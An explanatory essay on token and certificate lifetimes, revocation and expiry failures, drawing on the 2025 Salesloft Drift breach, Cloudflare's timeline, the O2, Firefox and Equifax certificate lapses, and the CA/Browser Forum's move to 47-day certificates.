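Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, investigated the break-in at Salesloft and dated it from 22 March to 5 September 2025, according to a summary in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June the thieves used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's systems at AWS and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop reported that September that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account.

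From 8 to 18 August the thieves exported large volumes of Salesforce data. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the thefts, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. On 9 August they also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they had taken tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

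Google knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft might have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later Hacker News article.

Ending the access took several separate actions:

| Date in 2025 | Action | Access it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens | Salesforce data |
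| About 28 August | Google revoked the Drift Email tokens | Google Workspace mail |
| By 5 September | Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed | All affected OAuth tokens |
| When each customer acted | Customers revoked the API keys they had given Drift | Services connected by API key |

In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce as a precaution, and told those who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they were not affected. Krebs on Security points out that the notice gave no indication that anyone had stolen tokens. Eight days later, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

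Because Drift's OAuth tokens were bound to its client keys, Salesloft could cancel them together by replacing those keys. It couldn't do the same for the API keys, which customers had to revoke one by one in each connected service. On 7 September Salesforce restored its connections to Salesloft's other products but kept Drift disabled (Salesforce, 2025).

None of these accounts gives the tokens' lifetimes, though Kolhe writes that many were months old and still active. Salesloft revoked both refresh and access tokens, so the thieves may have been using the refresh tokens to renew their access, but long-lived access tokens would have let them in for just as long. In either case, revocation ended the thefts, and no account mentions a token that expired in time to prevent one.

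### Four days of study and three minutes of copying

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company among the victims, published a second-by-second timeline. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record it held, counted accounts and users, studied how staff handled support cases, and looked up how many requests the system would accept. After a break of nearly two days, they returned on 16 August to count the cases.

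On 17 August the thieves logged in from a new address and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds. They deleted the record of the export within another 24 seconds, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Revoking the tokens prevented further access but could not protect the data already copied.

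Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced between 26 and 29 August. Until at least 26 August, therefore, the thieves held working credentials that did not depend on Drift. Cloudflare found no sign that they had used any of these tokens.

### What outlasts the token

Larsen, one of the Google analysts, warned that the thieves might have taken sensitive data before anyone revoked the tokens. An honest agent's actions can also have effects that outlast its access. If an agent receives write access to a database for 30 minutes to repair a table, its changes remain after the access ends on time.

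| What the agent leaves | State after the 30 minutes | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| An open connection | Works until the service checks the permission again | A check on every request |
| A nightly clean-up job | Runs under the database's own authority | Somebody deletes the job |
| An account for a reporting tool | Has its own password and perhaps no end date | Somebody closes the account |
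| A backup copy of the table | Stays readable to anyone who can open the folder | Somebody deletes every copy |
| A password that it read in the table | Works until its own expiry date, if it has one | The owner changes the password |

Most of these have a counterpart in the Drift case. The thieves had added a guest user and created workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account, and revoking Drift's tokens would not have removed them. Cloudflare removed all Salesloft software from its systems, partly to stop the thieves from returning through old sessions.

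A database could record which grant created each job and account, and end them when that grant lapses. The rule that a delegated token may not outlive its parent does this for tokens. Ending a job automatically would sometimes be the wrong choice, since the owner may want a nightly job to continue, but somebody would then have to decide to keep it. No such rule can delete data that a thief has already copied to another computer.

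The explosive in a deactivated mine is also residue. It stays in one place, and a crew can permanently dispose of it by blowing it up. Copied data may be in many places, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. A dead mine has no equivalent of the nightly job, which keeps running without anyone touching it.

In both fields, people have to take similar precautions when they don't know what is still dangerous. Clearance crews in Kuwait treated the duds they found as hazardous, and Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens without evidence that anyone had misused one.

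### How long a stolen token works

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full lifetime. The average is half the lifetime, which is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and 12 hours for a one-day token.

When tokens have different lifetimes, a thief who empties a store of them gets a disproportionate share of long-lived ones. Suppose a company issues one five-minute token and one one-day token every hour. At any moment the store holds 24 valid one-day tokens, but it holds a valid five-minute token only a twelfth of the time. Nearly all the valid tokens the thief takes will be one-day tokens, with an average of 12 hours left. Shortening the lifetimes of most tokens therefore does little to limit the damage from a theft if a few long-lived ones remain.

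Revocation shortens the exposure only if it takes effect before the token would have expired anyway. Let D be the time from the theft until the relying party refuses the token, including the time it takes somebody to notice. If D is less than L, the average exposure is

D − D²/(2L).

If D is equal to L or longer, the average stays at L/2.

| Token's life | No revocation | Revoked after 1 minute | After 1 hour | After 12 days |
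|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 54 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 minute | 59 minutes | 12 hours |
| 90 days | 45 days | 1 minute | 1 hour | 11.2 days |

The Drift tokens were revoked twelve days after their first known use. At that speed, revocation would not help with a one-day token, which would already have expired, but it would shorten exposure from a 90-day token by more than a month. An operator who usually takes days to discover a theft gains more from shorter token lifetimes than from faster revocation messages.

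All these figures assume that the thief can't renew. If the thief has a usable refresh token, L is how long the right to renew lasts. With a 30-day consent, the average exposure is 15 days, even if each access token lasts five minutes.

A thief who can't renew a stolen credential has to finish before it expires. The thieves at Cloudflare took about four and a half days from their first login to the end of the export. If they had held only a single five-minute token, copied at a random moment, they would have had about a one in three chance of having the 3 minutes 22 seconds needed for the export alone. They would also have needed to know in advance what to ask for. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside connections every week, so a stolen one would work for three and a half days on average, which is long enough for a thief who exports data without first studying what to take.

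### What only narrower permissions can limit

Software can do harm quickly. At ten calls a second, a five-minute token allows 3,000 calls, and a thief would have time for 1,500 on average. Revoking the token after one minute would still leave time for about 540. The number of calls is also a poor measure of the damage, since the thieves took Cloudflare's support cases in a single bulk job.

How much one call can do depends on the credential's permissions. At Cloudflare, the stolen credential let its holder list every type of record and export the text of support cases in bulk. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, so Drift may have needed to create support cases, but it probably did not need to export them all.

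Narrower connections limited the damage elsewhere. Elastic, a software company, found that the theft had exposed one email account through Drift Email but had not affected its Salesforce data. Google reported that the email tokens could open only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift. That restriction applied for as long as the tokens were valid, whether or not anyone had noticed the theft.

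A relying party can also restrict which network addresses it accepts requests from. Salesloft publishes the addresses that Drift uses, and the thieves connected from others, including some on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have refused those logins. But the thieves had been inside Drift's systems at AWS and might have found a way to send their requests from there.

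Tallam proposes that an AI agent's permissions depend on what it has already done. An agent that has read confidential material could lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even though each action is allowed on its own. His design also gives each permission its own lifetime, so an agent could read a table for an hour but write to it for only one minute.

A token that could create support cases but not read them would have given the thieves nothing to export, even if it never expired. They could still have filed false cases until somebody noticed and revoked it. An absolute limit on the token's lifetime would have stopped them on a fixed date, even if nobody had noticed.

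## When the lapse itself does harm

An absolute time limit stops an honest user on the same date as a thief, and how much that matters depends on what the permission was for. If an agent's permission to make payments lapses, the money stays in the account and somebody can renew the permission an hour later. If a mobile network can't run its software because a date has passed, millions of phones lose their connection. Expiry is fail-safe only where stopping is less dangerous than continuing, as with a mine or a payment but not a phone network, a burglar alarm or a patient monitor.

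Most of the documented failures involve digital certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, company or program. Like a token, it has an issuer and an end date, but it usually lasts for months or years, so the person who installed it may have left by the time it expires.

### A certificate inside a phone network

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, O2's mobile data services failed across the UK. A certificate had just expired in Ericsson software that manages phones' connections as they move around, and the software stopped working. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. O2 started its emergency procedures within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored services in stages to avoid overloading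 the network.

*Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (Ericsson, 2018) traced the fault to two versions of the software, used by customers in several countries. The technology publisher Packt reported that SoftBank's outage in Japan began at 13:39 local time, nine minutes after O2's, and lasted nearly four and a half hours. Every Ericsson packet switch at SoftBank's Tokyo and Osaka centres malfunctioned. A second site protects a network if there is a fire at the first, but it doesn't help when both sites share an expiry date.

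O2 didn't know about the certificate, so it could not have renewed it in time. Ericsson had written the certificate into the software, and O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find such a fault. Ofcom closed its investigation without finding a breach, and now asks phone companies how they manage expiry dates.

### Firefox loses its add-ons

Firefox accepts add-ons, small programs such as ad blockers, only if its maker, Mozilla, has signed them. In 2019 there were more than 15,000, and nearly all their signatures depended on one certificate. When that certificate expired early on 4 May, Firefox began disabling the add-ons. Each copy of Firefox rechecks its add-ons about once a day, so some users lost theirs immediately and others many hours later. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* estimates that 40 to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

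Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* reports that engineers shipped a new certificate in under nine hours, and that most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. Part of the delay occurred because Mozilla kept the key for creating such certificates offline as a security precaution, so an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. Some users permanently lost data that their add-ons had saved.

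Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) found that the team responsible for signing add-ons knew the certificate was about to expire but thought Firefox ignored the expiry date. The mistake was understandable, since Mozilla had disabled a similar check after an earlier incident. Staff had already created a replacement certificate and planned to deploy it, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019).

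Saint-Andre and Miller also ask whether the certificate's expiry should have affected add-ons that Mozilla signed while it was valid. An add-on that was harmless on 3 May was no more dangerous the next day. Firefox could have accepted such signatures indefinitely, but it would have needed reliable evidence of when Mozilla made them, because anyone who stole the signing key could backdate a new signature.

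### Equifax's inspection device

Equifax, which compiles the credit histories that lenders use, had installed a device to inspect network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, and when the certificate expired, the device let that traffic through uninspected. GAO's *Data Protection* reports that the certificate expired about ten months before the 2017 data breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* says the certificate went unrenewed for 19 months.

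The attackers got in through a software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix, and the expired certificate then helped them stay hidden. Over about 76 days, starting on 13 May, they ran about 9,000 queries, reached 51 databases and took personal data out in small amounts over encrypted connections. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate, inspection resumed, and the administrator saw signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the affected website offline the next day. The quick discovery is good evidence that a working inspection device would have exposed the attack much earlier.

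| Case | What stopped | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| O2, 2018 | Mobile data | Under 20 minutes |
| Firefox, 2019 | Most add-ons | About an hour at most |
| Equifax, 2017 | Inspection of encrypted traffic | A year or more |

Equifax's lapse was the worst kind because the expiry switched off a safeguard and left the dangerous activity running. Customers complain when their phones stop working, but nobody outside Equifax could tell that it had stopped inspecting its traffic. The House committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

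If the device had blocked traffic it couldn't inspect, customers couldn't have used the website, and staff would probably have found the expired certificate within hours. Equifax might reasonably have preferred to keep the website open, but then the device needed to raise an alarm that somebody would answer.

### Two failures in 2026

Certificates still expire unnoticed. On 17 October 2026 No-IP, an internet services company, told customers that the certificate for its mail server had expired and that their email programs might fail to send or receive messages. The notice, republished in Pingoru's *SSL certificate errors on mail.noip.com* (2026), advised them to use webmail, which still worked. No-IP had to wait for an outside email provider to help renew the certificate.

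A much larger failure, at Microsoft 365 on 31 August, may have had the same cause. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) infers an expired certificate from the error messages that customers received. Microsoft attributed the disruption to a "core authentication configuration", according to Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026). Such a configuration could include a certificate, but Microsoft's description doesn't confirm that one expired.

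### A minefield that ends too soon

A minefield can also protect the soldiers behind it. Suppose a small unit has to keep a road closed for 40 hours until reinforcements arrive. It chooses the 48-hour setting, but the mines start to self-destruct after 38 hours 24 minutes. For the last hour and a half, the minefield has gaps, and an enemy who hears the explosions may realize this.

The next setting is 15 days. A commander who chooses it can count on the minefield for the full 40 hours, but the road may stay dangerous for another 13 days. The commander could instead fire a second salvo of 48-hour mines at hour 36. This would keep the road closed until at least hour 74, and every mine that worked properly would be gone by hour 84. But the unit would need more ammunition and a gun still within range, and it might have neither after a day and a half of fighting.

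The person who chooses the setting therefore has a reason to choose a long one. Mines that expire too early harm the unit at once, whereas the harm from mines that last too long comes later and falls mostly on other people, such as farmers, refugees or another army's engineers. Software operators face a similar temptation, because an outage brings immediate complaints while a long-lived credential may never cause visible trouble. Microsoft, for example, stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after an outage.

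### A hundred renewals

Short lifetimes also give a long task more chances to fail. If an agent needs 500 minutes and its tokens last five minutes each, it must renew about 100 times. Suppose each renewal succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent doesn't retry. The share of tasks that finish is then

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

About one task in ten fails, even though the renewal service works 999 times in a thousand. The table gives the exact number of renewals after the first token.

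| Token's life | Renewals in 500 minutes | Tasks that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 499 | 60.7% |
| 5 minutes | 99 | 90.6% |
| 15 minutes | 33 | 96.8% |
| 1 hour | 8 | 99.2% |

Retries solve most of this problem if the failures are brief and unrelated. If the agent starts each renewal two-thirds of the way through the token's life, it has 100 seconds left for a second attempt. It now needs about 150 renewals, but each has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so about one task in 6,700 fails.

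Retries don't help if the issuer is down for longer than the token has left. To survive a 30-minute outage that begins just as renewal is due, an agent that renews at two-thirds of the token's life needs tokens that last 90 minutes. Anyone who stole the token in use could then use it for an hour on average, compared with 3 minutes 20 seconds for a five-minute token. The operator therefore has to decide how long an outage the agent should survive, since tolerating a longer one gives a thief more time to use a stolen token.

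### Stopping points, warnings and grace periods

A task that can stop safely needs less protection from expiry. Suppose an agent is moving 50,000 customer records to a new database in 100 batches. If the database saves each batch completely or not at all, a lapse wastes at most one batch of work, and another agent can continue from the last batch saved. If it doesn't save batches this way, the lapse might leave some customers in both databases and others in neither.

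A warning gives the owner time to renew only if somebody receives it and understands what will happen at expiry. Mozilla's staff knew the expiry date but misjudged the effect, while O2 did not know the certificate existed.

A grace period keeps a credential working for a while after its end date. Mozilla improvised one in 2019 by sending out a temporary change that stopped Firefox from rechecking add-ons, which helped users whose add-ons still worked. While the change was in effect, Firefox would also have been slower to disable an add-on whose signature was invalid for a reason more serious than expiry.

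| Measure | What it saves | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stopping points | All work except the current batch | No extra time, if the service checks permission before saving each batch |
| Warning before the end | Time to renew | Little, although a thief can imitate renewal notices |
| Grace period with full permissions | Possibly the whole task | The same extra time with a stolen credential |
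| Grace period for clean-up only | Enough time to undo or close unfinished work | Extra time, but only for those operations |

A fixed grace period, like a tolerance for clock error, affects short-lived tokens most, and users will come to depend on it. It is easier to justify if it covers only clean-up and the owner gets an alert each time an agent uses it. If a system must keep running, as a phone network must, it may be better to let it continue for days after a credential expires while raising a loud alarm, because a certain outage is worse than a small risk of misuse.

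### From 398 days to 47

Web certificates are the largest current experiment in shorter lifetimes. A browser checks a site's certificate before it opens an encrypted (HTTPS) connection. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime, and in April 2025 it voted to cut it from 398 days to 47. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted yes.

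*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the schedule:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

As of December 2026, new certificates can last at most 200 days, but one issued the day before that limit took effect can last until April 2027. By 2029, issuers will also have to recheck that an applicant controls the web address if their last check is more than ten days old, a much shorter period than they are allowed now.

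The Forum's main reason for shorter lifetimes is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue. If a company sells its web address, its old certificate may stay valid, and the company could use it to impersonate the new owner. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from certificates that issuers should never have granted, and make it easier to replace weak cryptography.

Revocation could deal with some of these problems, but the Forum considers it too weak to rely on. Several parties have to act, the services that report revocations can be slow or unavailable, and issuers don't always revoke bad certificates on time. The Forum calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable", and, like a mine's timer, they work without anyone having to send a message.

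Most members that abstained accepted the aim but doubted the pace. In the mailing-list thread that begins with Wilson's *Voting Period Begins* (2025), the Japanese issuer JPRS questioned whether the timetable was realistic. IdenTrust saw no proven security benefit for certificates whose issuers also verify the organization behind the site. South Korea's interior ministry expected more work and less continuous service, though its message arrived too late to count.

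The Taiwanese issuer TWCA feared that some sites would give up HTTPS. AppViewX, which sells certificate software, explains in *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* that browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a mild one for a site with no encryption. A small site that keeps missing renewals might therefore keep more visitors by dropping HTTPS. AppViewX replies that earlier cuts to certificate lifetimes prompted similar warnings, yet HTTPS use kept growing. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because after those cuts owners could still manage an annual renewal by hand.

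### Does frequent expiry prevent outages?

Some supporters argue that 47-day certificates will reduce outages, because nobody can renew so often by hand and owners will have to automate. The Forum is more cautious, listing better automation as an "ancillary benefit" and warning that automation does not solve every problem.

The argument has some merit, because people forget a task that comes up every few years, and the staff who last did it may have left. A monthly renewal exposes a broken process while somebody still remembers how it works. Automation also helps when an issuer has to revoke certificates at short notice. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, reports that GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates in October 2026 because of a documentation error, and that browsers stopped trusting some government sites. In a notice republished in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com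 Revoked* (2026), one affected company, Etail Solutions, stressed that nobody had compromised its certificate, but it still had to install a new one. An owner whose software can replace a certificate within minutes would barely notice a revocation like this.

However, automation has to be much more reliable than the manual work it replaces. If owners renew two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life, a 398-day certificate needs about 1.4 renewals a year and a 47-day certificate nearly 12. If people fail to renew in time in 2% of cases, automation must fail in no more than about 0.24% of cases to keep the number of outages from rising.

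That seems achievable for an ordinary website, because the software has about 16 days to retry. Several issuers and hosting companies had trouble in November 2026. Pingoru's *Service outage* (2026) lists three major outages that month at the issuer ZeroSSL. Cloudflare asked customers to pause some certificate changes, though certificates already in use there kept working (*SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue*, 2026). A website with two weeks left before its certificate expires can wait out such a problem, but an agent whose credential expires in 100 seconds cannot.

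Automation can also report success while visitors still receive the old certificate. *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026), by 12happy, which sells website monitoring, lists the usual causes. The renewal program may save a new file that the web server never loads, or a second server may keep its own copy of the old certificate. Users suspected a fault of this kind when British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi reportedly failed on 30 November, though the cause is unknown. The remedy is to check from outside which certificate each server presents.

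There is little evidence yet on whether shorter certificate lifetimes will reduce outages, because the first 200-day certificates reached their end dates only in October 2026. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* states that 72% of organizations had a certificate-related outage in the past 12 months, but the company sells help with certificates, and a single figure can't establish a trend. Shorter lifetimes could plausibly reduce outages on public websites if owners automate the whole process, including the final check. Otherwise, shorter lifetimes will probably cause more outages.

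The argument is much weaker for certificates elsewhere. The Forum's rules cover servers that people can reach over the internet, so they would not have applied to Firefox's signing certificate and almost certainly not to the one inside Ericsson's software. For systems like these, Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on test machines to a future date and seeing what stops working. Ericsson could have found its fault that way before the software reached O2. At Equifax, the test would also have needed to check whether anyone received an alarm when inspection stopped.
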